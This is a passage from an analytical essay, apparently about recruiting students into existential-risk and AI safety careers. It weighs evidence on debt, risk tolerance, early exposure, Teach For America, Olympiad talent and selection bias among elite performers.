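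Higher Education Strategy Associates, in *Does Debt Affect Career Choice?*, says the university is obviously Princeton. It also reports that students who received no aid, and so were unaffected by the change, took jobs with much the same pay as before. Among those who received aid, the grants moved people mainly from lower-paid private jobs into non-profit organisations, while the share going into investment banking and consulting did not fall. Paying off loans might therefore help a recruiter compete with lower-paying private employers, but probably not with investment banks.

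The consultancy doubts that results from Princeton apply to students in general. The objection is reasonable but matters less here, because recruiters for existential risk work concentrate on universities like Princeton.

New York University's law school already repaid the loans of graduates who took low-paid public interest jobs. For the classes of 1998 to 2001, it also held a lottery for a grant covering two-thirds of tuition, which turned into a loan if the student went into other work. Of 270 applicants, 141 won a grant for one to three years. Field (2006), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, compared the winners with the losers.

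Suppose tuition costs $15,000 a year. Over three years a winner borrows $15,000 and a loser borrows $45,000. If both take public interest jobs, the school pays off both debts over the next ten years. If both join private firms, the winner owes the school another $30,000, so each ends up $45,000 in debt. The two packages are worth the same, so a graduate who cared only about money would choose the same job under either.

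The students did not behave that way. In classes where the lottery could not have affected who enrolled, winners were 36% to 45% more likely than losers to take a first job in public interest law, so if 20 in 100 losers took such jobs, 27 to 29 in 100 winners would. When applicants learned the result before deciding whether to enrol, winners were nearly twice as likely as losers to enrol.

Field concludes that people dislike being in debt even when someone else will pay it off. Rothstein and Rouse think a shortage of cash explains their own results better, partly because graduates with more debt were more likely to break a promise to donate to the university. The two explanations imply different remedies. A recruit who is short of cash needs a higher stipend, but one who hates owing money may turn down an employer that promises to repay her loans and accept one that pays for her training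 in advance.

Survey results are less consistent. Higher Education Strategy Associates asked students to choose between pairs of job features, such as high earnings and fulfilling work, and found little sign that borrowers cared more about earnings. *Association between medical student debt and choice of specialty* reports that most studies based on financial aid records find no link between medical students' debt and the specialty they choose, but most surveys of students do. Some students may blame debt for a choice they would have made anyway.

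Others feel trapped by debt. One respondent in *The Impact of Student Debt on Career Choices*, which covers doctoral students and graduates in public health, wanted to work for small local non-profits but owed more than $200,000. The obstacle was debt rather than a spouse or child, so a count of family commitments would not have included it.

### Does tolerance of risk fall with age?

Young people might also join more readily because they mind risk less. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015) studied how willingness to take risks changes with age, using two large surveys that follow many of the same people from year to year. The Dutch survey included six questions about financial risk every year from 1993 to 2011. In the German survey, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in six of the years between 2004 and 2011. In both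 countries, willingness fell steadily from early adulthood to about 65, and then more slowly.

A decline in appetite for risk with age is hard to establish because a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth. If 60-year-olds are more cautious than 25-year-olds, the reason could be ageing, a cautious generation or a frightening year. Dohmen and colleagues replaced the survey year with economic growth, assuming that a year affects people's appetite for risk mainly through the economy, and still found a decline with age.

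Risk taking may change too little with age to guide recruiters. *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* measured how people of different ages chose between safe and risky options. When people could only gain, older participants took fewer risks, but the correlation with age was −0.103, so age accounted for about 1% of the variation. Age made no difference when people could only lose.

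A student who gives up a university place or a good job offer risks something she already has, and on this evidence she may be no more willing to take that risk than her parents. However, choices in experiments are an imperfect guide to career decisions. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of risk measures finds that such choices are considerably less stable over time than people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks.

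Risk tolerance is a poor explanation of who joins a cause. It falls from early adulthood onwards, but in Beyerlein and Hipp's study, willingness to protest rose until age 44.

### Students who left Harvard and MIT

In August 2025 Forbes reported that some students were leaving Harvard and MIT because they feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people. Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023, told the magazine she was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. According to elmerdata.ai's *No Fate But What We Make*, Adam Kaufman gave up physics and computer science at Harvard to work at Redwood Research.

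The wave of dropouts that the blog calls rare was small. A recent Harvard graduate from the same circle of students estimated that about ten people in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years, and expected many more to follow. The graduate also thought that more than 100 students in the city were considering work on AI safety. These are one participant's estimates, but they suggest that most of the students who took the danger seriously stayed at university.

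Some of them had little choice. The graduate would probably have left by the third year but, as an international student, needed a degree to remain in the United States. Such a student may have no partner, children or debts and still be unable to leave. Money and family matter too. A Canadian who had just finished a computer science degree was living on savings while applying for fellowships, and had worried that relatives who doubted the danger would not understand a decision to work on AI safety instead of studying.

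The main argument for leaving university is that time may be short. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had helped run its AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, every year at university shortens an already short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. One year is 20% of a five-year career, compared with 2.5% of a forty-year career.

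The argument therefore depends on the forecast. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told the same magazine that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years. Vincent James Hooper, writing in the Times of Israel, defended the students by pointing out that researchers as prominent as Hinton and Bengio had warned of the danger. But a student can accept those warnings and still doubt that AGI will arrive before graduation, because the warnings are more about how dangerous AGI would be than about when it will arrive.

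Even if the forecast is correct, a year outside university is worth little without useful work to do. When friends asked whether to drop out, the Harvard graduate would reply, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate strongly encouraged those who had a full-time job in AI safety waiting for them, but not those who planned to study alone and look for work, because a student can do both while enrolled and has no gap to explain to employers. A doctoral student advising an undergraduate in a similar position added that a degree may become more valuable as AI improves, because employers will find it harder to tell applicants apart with test tasks.

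Students can also gain time without dropping out. The graduate designed a degree with few demanding compulsory courses and estimated that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety, but missed some advanced statistics that would have been useful later. Students who already have a job offer can instead take a leave of absence. If AGI comes soon, they will have used the time well, and if Marcus is right, they can go back and finish the degree.

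## Does meeting a cause early change a career?

Recruiters usually hope that a person who meets the cause at 19 will choose different courses, then a different first job, and end up in a different career. Few students make the more dramatic choice to leave Harvard or MIT because of AI. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether meeting the cause of existential risk early changes a career. The evidence comes from surveys of when people in the field first heard of it, and from better-designed studies of other kinds of early contact, such as growing up near inventors or teaching for two years in a poor school.

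### When people in the field first heard of it

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on longtermist priorities or were interested in doing so. They had first come across effective altruism or closely related ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean of about 21, and about 27% had been 18 or younger. Often nobody had recruited them in person. Only 79 of the 217 respondents described a first contact in which a friend, relative or other personal connection played any part, and many of the others had found the ideas through a website, blog or book.

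The movement's own survey, which anyone can answer, gives higher ages. David Moss, who works on the survey at Rethink Priorities, reported in a reply to *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* that respondents in 2024 had first got involved at a median age of 24 and a mean of 26.7. The two surveys cover different events, and someone may hear of the movement at 20 but not get involved until 24. The average age at joining has also risen, from around 25 among the earliest recruits to around 28 among recent ones, which is well past the age of a typical undergraduate.

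The most direct support for recruiting students comes from *EA Survey 2020* (Moss, 2021), which compared people's self-reported engagement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the age at which they had joined effective altruism. Engagement was highest among those who had joined at about 20 and lower among those who had joined younger or older. The peak stayed near 20 whether people had joined recently or years before.

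That curve counts against starting recruitment at school. Still, Open Philanthropy's respondents thought, on average, that 16 would have been the best age for them to encounter these ideas. But people who came to the field through university can only guess how they would have responded four years earlier.

### Why ages at entry cannot settle the question

We would expect a young average age if recruiters mostly talked to young people. Suppose they approach 900 students and 100 professionals, and 2% of each group joins. The movement gains 18 students and 2 professionals, so 90% of its recruits are students, even though students were no more likely to join than professionals.

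Moss thinks people give this explanation too much weight. He argues that university groups and similar outreach account for only a small minority of recruits, and that most people first hear of the movement in ways open to all ages. He also reports that awareness seems highest among people aged 25 to 44, though this estimate is very uncertain because so few people have heard of the movement. If he is right, the age pattern needs another explanation. Young adults may be more interested, as recruiters believe, or the blogs and podcasts that carry these ideas may have young audiences.

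Older people may also hear of the movement but find little place in it. One commenter on the same post, who had discovered it at 40 and was now 50, wrote that some employers look for signs of commitment, such as volunteering and going to retreats, that are hard for people with families to show. The commenter added that some employers also set timed work tests, which suit younger minds. If so, a survey of the people who were hired would partly measure how the movement hires.

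A more serious problem with Open Philanthropy's sample is that the funder chose it. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had mostly come to notice since 2017. It invited 242 people and 217 answered, so refusals can't have distorted the results much. But somebody who joined a student group at 19, lost interest and became an accountant would not have been invited. *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose's overview of the findings, calls this a big limitation and describes the survey as "primarily data about success stories".

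People leaving the movement can also produce a peak in engagement among those who joined at 20. Suppose 100 people join at 20 and another 100 at 35, and 30 in each group become highly engaged. Of the other 70 in each group, 50 of the younger recruits lose touch with the movement, but only 10 of the older ones do. A later survey finds that 30 of the 50 remaining younger recruits are highly engaged, or 60%, compared with 30 of the 90 remaining older ones, or 33%. The younger group looks almost twice as committed, even though the same number of people became highly engaged in both groups.

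Moss warns that departures could explain why younger people appear more engaged. To reduce this problem, he looked only at the 807 respondents who had joined between 2017 and 2019 and so had had less time to leave. Younger people were still more engaged, which makes it less likely that departures explain the whole pattern, though a student can easily leave within a year. Running a local group also puts a person near the top of the engagement scale, and a 20-year-old can do that in their spare time without having made any decision about a career.

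### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether early contact with a cause changes careers, a researcher needs to compare people who had that contact with equally interested people who did not. An introductory course with more suitable applicants than places could create these two groups by allocating places by lottery. The researcher would then follow both groups for at least five years, including people who lost interest, and look up their jobs in public profiles instead of relying on replies to an email. Some applicants who lost the lottery would find another course or read the same books, which would shrink the difference between the groups, so the researcher would have to record that too.

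The trial would have to be large because few people in either group would enter the field. If 2% of the losers and 4% of the winners eventually worked on existential risk, the researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No single student group has that many applicants, but several dozen could pool theirs.

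Even that would show only that contact works, while recruiters claim that *early* contact works better. Testing their claim would take a second lottery among people in their thirties or forties, to compare the course's effect at the two ages. If the course changed the careers of 2 in 100 people in both groups, its effect would give recruiters no reason to prefer the young.

### Growing up among inventors

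Economists have come closer to answering this question for inventors. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2019) linked American patent and tax records to study the childhoods of 1.2 million inventors. It found that children of inventors were far more likely to become inventors themselves. The team's 2017 slides for Brookings give the rates as 18 per thousand, compared with 2 per thousand among other children.

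Inventors may pass on ability, money and good schools to their children as well as early exposure to invention, so exposure may not explain all of the ninefold difference. To separate these explanations, the study used the narrow class of technology in which each person patented. A child might inherit a general talent for invention, but is unlikely to inherit a talent for one class of device that does not extend to similar classes. A good school should help a future inventor in every class. So if children tend to patent in the same class that surrounded them as they grew up, exposure is the more plausible cause.

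Bell and colleagues found that children exposed to invention through their families or neighbourhoods were more likely to become inventors. So were children whose families moved to a highly inventive area when they were young. Girls were more likely to go on to patent in a given technology class if they grew up in an area where many women did so, but the number of men patenting in that class made no difference.

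This is evidence about careers, or at least about an achievement in one, because a patent is a public record rather than a statement of intent. The study did not measure what the children believed, so it doesn't show whether they came to admire inventors, learned from them how the work is done, or got their first job through a neighbour. A recruiter would count any of these as a success, but each calls for a different programme. The finding about girls also suggests that who makes the introduction matters, which is a problem for a movement in which more than two-thirds of survey respondents are men.

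Women and people from poor families are as scarce among the inventors of highly influential patents as among inventors in general. If the most gifted people became inventors regardless of exposure, these groups would be less scarce among the inventors of highly influential patents. The finding suggests that a lack of exposure keeps out the best potential inventors along with the rest. It is evidence against a common objection to recruiting, that outstanding people will find an important cause by themselves.

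The comparison with student recruiting is limited because these children spent years among inventors, while a reading group meets for an hour a week during one term. Invention was also an established occupation with employers who could hire them. A student who becomes enthusiastic about preventing engineered pandemics may find very few openings.

### Two years in a classroom

Teach For America, a non-profit, recruits able graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. It hopes they will keep fighting educational inequality afterwards, whatever career they choose. It looks for strong academic records and leadership ability, and does not require teaching experience. In 2010 it received more than 46,000 applications for just over 4,000 places.

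Since 2007, Teach For America has scored finalists on how well it predicts they would teach, and has used the score as a guide to fill its places. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups differ very little, and neither applicants nor interviewers know in advance where the cut-off will fall. If the groups later lead different lives, the programme is the likely reason.

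The cut-off was not absolute. Staff gave borderline candidates a second look, and about a fifth of those who received an offer declined it. Crossing the line therefore raised the chance of serving by about 36 percentage points, not 100. The study corrects for this with a ratio:

effect of serving = (jump in the outcome at the cut-off) / (jump in the share who served)

If the share working in schools is 13 points higher just above the line, for example, the effect of serving is 13/36, or about 36 percentage points. This result applies to people near the line, whose chance of serving depended on which side they fell on. It is weaker evidence about the applicants whom Teach For America was sure to want.

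Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the 2007 applicants one to two years after the successful ones had finished teaching. Serving raised the chance of working in a school by 36.5 percentage points, and of working in education of any kind by 43.3 points. Those who had served were also 35.5 points more likely to believe the achievement gap between groups of pupils can be closed, and 38.2 points more likely to think teachers matter most to how well pupils do. Political beliefs showed no clear change.

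These effects are very large, and at least one looks too large. Among respondents below the cut-off, 53% strongly disagreed that teachers can do little to ensure that most pupils achieve at a high level. The study estimates that serving raised this share by 65 percentage points, which would bring it to 118%. The applicants whose selection depended on the cut-off may have started well below 53%, but it is at least as likely that the estimate is exaggerated. Only 31% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey. The response rate did not jump at the cut-off, which is reassuring, but respondents on the two sides could still have differed in unmeasured ways.

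Inertia may explain part of the effect on careers. After two years in a classroom, a person has experience, colleagues and often a job to keep. The estimated effect of serving on whether people wanted to work in education in future was large but not statistically significant, so some of those still in schools may have stayed while they decided what to do. More time had passed for applicants from 2003 to 2006, and those who had served were still more likely to work in education. But the evidence for this group is weaker, because applicants who had met the admission criteria were about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey.

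A later and larger study, Mo and Conn's *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (2018), used the same kind of cut-off for applicants from 2007 to 2013, about 19,000 of whom completed a survey mainly about their beliefs. Serving made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to blame poverty on an unfair society rather than on laziness. It lowered an index of racial resentment by 12.6 points and support for the American political system by 10.4 points. The survey ran in 2015 and 2016, so some of these people had left the classroom six years earlier.

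Mo and Conn did not study careers as an outcome, but they did check household income, because former participants might have chosen lower-paid jobs. They found no meaningful difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, since many young graduates outside teaching also earn modest salaries. Still, only one survey, which had a low response rate, provides evidence of changed careers, compared with two for changed beliefs.

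The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. A study by Doug McAdam, who had studied Freedom Summer, and Cynthia Brandt compared Teach For America participants from the 1990s with applicants who had won a place and turned it down. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, it found that people who completed the programme were less active in civic life and less likely to vote. A later study, *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, used the large pool of applicants to estimate the causal effect of serving, and found that it made people more likely to vote. The studies covered different cohorts, so the programme itself may have changed. But people who turn down a place probably have other plans, some of which may involve more public service than teaching does.

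The main limitation of these studies for recruiters is that all the participants had already met the cause. They had heard of Teach For America, liked the idea and gone through several rounds of interviews, and the cut-off decided only who got to do the work. The studies are therefore good evidence that two years of full-time paid work can change what young people do next, but they provide no evidence that a talk or a reading group can. Nearly all the participants were also recent graduates, so the studies don't show whether a 45-year-old would have changed less.

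### An evening talk at Harvard

Most contact with the idea of existential risk lasts much less than two years. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions.

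*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if its developers carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

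Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The contrast is only suggestive because the groups are so small, but it fits the idea that a first encounter has more effect than later ones.

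It provides very little evidence about young people, since only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates, while 13 were retired. University members did not differ significantly from other participants. If anything, the evening showed that adults of many ages will revise their stated opinion when they hear a new argument.

The survey also does not show that anyone's career changed. Respondents were asked about their current role but not their career plans, and there was no follow-up and no control group that heard a different talk. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they answered minutes after listening to its author, who later helped write the study. Even if they all kept their new opinion, most might never act on it, just as most people in Beyerlein and Hipp's survey who were willing to march had not done so.

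### Settled interests and early commitment

Even if early contact steers students towards a particular career, the benefit to them and to the field depends on whether that career suits them. At 19, a student may not know this, and the recruiter may not either.

Psychologists usually sort work interests into six broad types, such as investigative (research and analysis) and enterprising (leading and persuading). In *The Stability of Vocational Interests From Early Adolescence to Middle Adulthood* (2005), Douglas Low, Mijung Yoon, Brent Roberts and James Rounds combined 66 studies that measured the same people's interests more than once between the ages of 12 and 40. Stability here means that someone keener on research than most people at one age is still keener than most at a later age. Stability changed little during adolescence, rose sharply between 18 and 22, and remained high for the next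 two decades.

This is somewhat reassuring for recruiters, because a student's interest in analysis or persuasion at 21 is a fair guide to what she will like at 40, though interests at 15 are a poorer guide. But these are interests in kinds of work, not in causes. Someone who loves careful analysis can do it for a pandemic research group, an insurance company or a museum, so the study does not show that a student's concern about extinction will last.

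Interests that are stable in this sense can still shift across a whole age group. A 2018 review by Kevin Hoff, Daniel Briley, Colleen Wee and James Rounds pooled 49 longitudinal studies and found that, during young adulthood, interest in working with people tends to grow while interest in working with things stays level or falls. A student who joins to do technical research at 20 may therefore want to manage a team or work on policy at 30. That could help a field with too few managers, provided she hasn't trained too narrowly to switch.

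Estimates of how much fit matters depend a good deal on how researchers measure it. When Hoff and other colleagues (2020) combined studies that compared people's measured interests with the content of their jobs, the correlation with job satisfaction was 0.19, so interests explained less than 4% of the variation. An older review by Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) used a broader definition of fit that included skills and needs, and found a correlation of 0.56 with satisfaction and −0.46 with intending to quit. Part of the gap must come from studies that ask the same employees whether the job suits them and whether they like it, since a contented person will say yes to both. But people also learn things about a job by doing it that an interest questionnaire would not have revealed. Advisers should not expect such a questionnaire to identify the right career for a student.

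In *Discovering One's Talent* (2011), Ofer Malamud tested the value of that kind of learning by comparing how often graduates of English and Scottish universities went into an occupation unrelated to their degree. Students in England normally choose their subject before they arrive at university, whereas students in Scotland have traditionally studied several subjects for the first two years and specialised afterwards.

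The comparison can help distinguish between the two main views of education because they make opposite predictions. If a degree mainly provides specific skills, English graduates should switch less, because they have spent longer acquiring skills they would have to abandon. They should switch more if studying a subject also teaches students whether they like it and are good at it, because they had to choose before finding out. Malamud found that they switched more, so for many of them, leaving a bad match was evidently worth the loss of specialised training.

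England and Scotland differ in other ways, including the jobs available, and choosing a degree subject is only roughly like choosing a cause. Still, the result is a reason for caution about asking a first-year student to commit to AI safety research. She may later find that she dislikes it, after skipping the courses that would have prepared her for something else.

How long someone should spend trying out roles depends on how many working years they have left. Suppose a recruit's work is worth 3 units a year in a role that suits her and 1 in a role that doesn't, and each role has an even chance of suiting her. If she commits to the first role she hears of, she can expect 2 units a year from the start. If she first spends two years trying out two roles and producing nothing, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one suits her, so she can expect 2.5 units a year afterwards. Trying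 out roles first therefore produces more in total only if she has more than ten working years left, including the two she spends exploring.

| Years available | Commits at once | Explores for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 80 | 95 |

Over a normal career, she does better to explore. The two plans break even at ten years, and if she has only five, she should commit at once. Students who expect powerful AI very soon tend to reason this way. The example exaggerates the difference between the plans, because people can usually leave a role that turns out to be wrong, and they usually produce something while exploring.

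Recruiters can meet students early and still let them explore other careers. A first-year student can learn about extinction risk in one term, spend one summer in a laboratory and another in a government office, and decide at 23. If early contact works as it did for the children who grew up among inventors, it will have made her aware of a career she might otherwise never have considered. Malamud's results are evidence against pressing her to choose a specialism before she has tried any of the work.

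## Can the most able be picked out young?

Even recruiters who leave students free to explore several careers must choose which students to spend time on. Many look for the most able because they assume that a few people will produce most of the field's results and that those people already stand out at 19.

### How unequal research output is

Scientists differ enormously in how much they publish. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of scientists with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². If 600 chemists publish one paper each, about 150 publish two, 67 publish three and 6 publish ten. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In most of them, a heavy-tailed distribution fitted performance better than a bell curve.

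Part of this inequality comes from the choice of measure. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that counts of rare achievements will always look lopsided, because most people score zero, and that broader measures of job performance come closer to a bell curve. Paper counts also overstate the output of laboratory heads, who put their names on what their groups write.

Unequal results can arise without unequal ability. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each have a 1% chance of making an important discovery. About ten will make one, and those ten will account for every important discovery, but no test could have identified them at 19. In that case, a recruiter should bring in as many competent people as the field can employ. Careful selection is useful only if lasting differences between people cause much of the inequality in results.

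Existential risk work produces fewer countable results than academic science, so the claim rests mostly on an analogy between the two. An official who persuades a government to tighten laboratory security leaves no citation record, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. 80,000 Hours rightly lists the claim among its assumptions.

### Mathematical talent at 13 and at 17

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University, using the SAT, an American university entrance test, to find exceptional 12- and 13-year-olds. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 of them, all in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, about forty years later. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, far more than in the general population, and together the 1,650 had published 7,572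 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. An earlier follow-up found that the top quarter of the top 1% later earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter.

The study can't separate the effect of ability from the effects of other advantages. Many of these children had ambitious families, and some took accelerated courses because of their scores. Recruiters can ignore this problem if they only want to predict success, but it matters more if they hope to cause it.

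Better evidence about the extreme top comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% gave a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the profession, and 0.2% won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Those with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate, and they published more and were cited more.

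A gold medallist at the Olympiad was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The gap is impressive because the doctoral graduates had already chosen mathematics and proved themselves in it, while the medallists were still at school. However, the Fields Medal goes only to people aged 40 or under, which favours mathematicians who succeed early.

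In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) matched the winners of 126 science awards between 2010 and 2023 with the records of five science Olympiads, rather than relying on the Fields Medal. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists. Among former undergraduates of leading universities, Caltech's had the highest rate, at one in 862.

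Other subjects gave much weaker signals. Competitors in mathematics won 82% of the awards that went to former Olympiad participants, including 11 awards outside mathematics. Only one award went to a former chemistry competitor, and none went to a former biology competitor. The biology Olympiad began in 1990, so most of its participants are still young for a major prize, but for now recruiters looking for future biosecurity researchers have no comparable signal. Two of the three researchers also belong to the Global Talent Fund, and they recommend giving more scholarships on the basis of Olympiad results. They leave open whether competing itself helps people succeed later.

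Talent that is spotted early may still go unused. Agarwal and Gaule found that, among participants with equal scores, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics publications and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. A recruiter may therefore make more difference to a strong competitor from a poor country than to one whom several rich universities are already trying to recruit.

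Even very gifted students often make little use of what recruiters offer. Gaule and other researchers took 620 students nominated by national Olympiad organisations and randomly gave some of them a place on an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. About half of those given a place hardly took part. What the researchers knew about the students beforehand explained only about 10% of the variation in how much they engaged.

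### Why top juniors and top adults are mostly different people

A review published in *Science* in December 2025 seems to contradict all this. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top internationally in sport, science, music, chess and other professions. They concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are largely different people. In sport and in chess, the two groups were nearly 90% different.

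The calculation for sport starts from two findings. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as adults. Of those who competed internationally as adults, 28% had done so as juniors. If *p* is the first share and *r* the second, the proportion of people in either group who belong to both is

overlap = *p* / (1 + *p*(1 − *r*)/*r*)

Out of every 100 international juniors, 18 reach that level as adults. These 18 make up 28% of the adult group, so that group has about 64 members, 46 of whom were not international juniors. Together the two groups contain 146 people, of whom 18, or about 12%, belong to both. The review gives 13%, probably because it used unrounded figures.

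An 18% success rate is still far above the rate for other young athletes. Güllich and colleagues report that international juniors are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior championships, but 49 is an odds ratio. An 18% chance means odds of 18 to 82. Odds 49 times lower give the other athletes a chance of about 0.44%, so international juniors are about 40 times as likely to succeed. The table applies these rates to 100,000 young athletes, assuming that 1% of them compete internationally as juniors.

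| | Reach international level as adults | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| All other young athletes | 440 | 98,560 | 99,000 |

Former international juniors make up 180 of the 620 successful adults, or 29%, which is close to the 28% in the review. Most successful adults come from the other athletes because there are 99 times as many of them. A scout with room for 1,000 athletes and no other information would still do better to take the juniors, since 180 of them would succeed, compared with four or five of 1,000 others.

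Overlap figures can also look low because the groups differ in size. The review compares children in the top 1% for cognitive ability, using a sample from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, with people in the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties, and finds that the two groups are 99% different. Even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would have been 80% different, because top earners are five times as numerous. But chance alone would produce a figure of about 99%, so on this figure childhood ability hardly predicted a top salary. Salary is a poor measure of success in research, however, because a gifted mathematician who becomes a professor may earn less than a mediocre banker.

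### The trouble with studying only the best

The review's more surprising claim is that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had done worse when young than the others. Güllich and colleagues found this when they compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who reached only national class, and 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who did not win. Chess players ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher, on average, than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower.

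Critics objected within days. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review had conditioned on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Here the collider is membership of the elite, which may depend on both early success and later achievement. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance rise together in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

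An invented example shows how this could happen with Nobel prizes. Suppose nominators put forward everyone who makes a major discovery, but those with a lesser discovery only if they were already well known for their early work. Half of those with a major discovery win the prize, and nobody else does.

| Early record | Scientists | Major discovery | Lesser discovery | Nominated | Win | Winners per 100 nominees |
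|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

A strong early record doubles a scientist's chance of winning the prize, from 1% to 2%. But scientists with a weak early record can be nominated only for a major discovery, so among nominees they win five times as often as those with a strong one. A researcher who studied only nominees would wrongly conclude that a slow start helps.

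Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They considered restriction of range (too little variation among top performers for a relationship to show) and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones), and argued that neither statistical artefact explains a negative relationship. Restriction of range is a real danger in this research, and Kell and Wai, in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, blame it for many failures to find links between experts' traits and their skill. But it usually shrinks a positive relationship without reversing it, so the reply is fair on that point. It does not answer the collider objection, because the kind of selection shown in the table does reverse the relationship.

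The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* extends the criticism with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can make early advantages appear to weaken or reverse among world-class adults, and that the result depends heavily on how narrowly researchers define the elite.

How far this undermines the review depends on how people entered each sample. Nobel nominators may well favour scientists with an early reputation, and national squads may keep athletes who won as juniors. The objection is weaker for the chess players, who were chosen on adult ranking alone, but that comparison is between 15 players and nine. So the evidence that a slow start helps is poor, but the finding that many top adults started slowly is sound.

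Recruiters can make the same mistake with their own records. One paper claimed that scores on the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for entry to American graduate schools, do not help predict who completes a physics doctorate. Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, blamed the result partly on restriction of range and a bias like the one in the Nobel example. Students who get in with low scores usually have some other strength, such as research experience, which helps them finish. A fellowship that finds no link between its participants' test scores and their later success should hesitate before dropping the test, because it has no data on how the people it rejected did later.

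### Does breadth mark out future high achievers?

Recruiters could also look for experience in other disciplines, since the review found that the best adults had more of it than runners-up. World-class athletes had, on average, practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more fields, both inside and outside science, than winners of national science awards. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written more works across all genres, but less successful if the composer had written more operas in the same genre.

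Güllich and colleagues express these differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For breadth, *d* was 0.58 in science, 0.51 in sport and 0.39 in music. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that about 72% of the laureates had more breadth than the average national award winner. This is a moderate difference, and the two groups overlap substantially.

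They suggest three explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, which also seems to be how Malamud's Scottish graduates benefited. Trying several may also make people better learners, or make them less likely to burn out or get stuck in work they no longer enjoy. Güllich advises supporting young people in two or three disciplines, which need not be related, in *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from his university, RPTU.

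The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the same comparisons within the elite. Broad interests may also be a sign of wealth or confidence. Semafor's *Late bloomers tend to outperform child prodigies, study says* (2026) points out that researchers can't assign children to careers at random.

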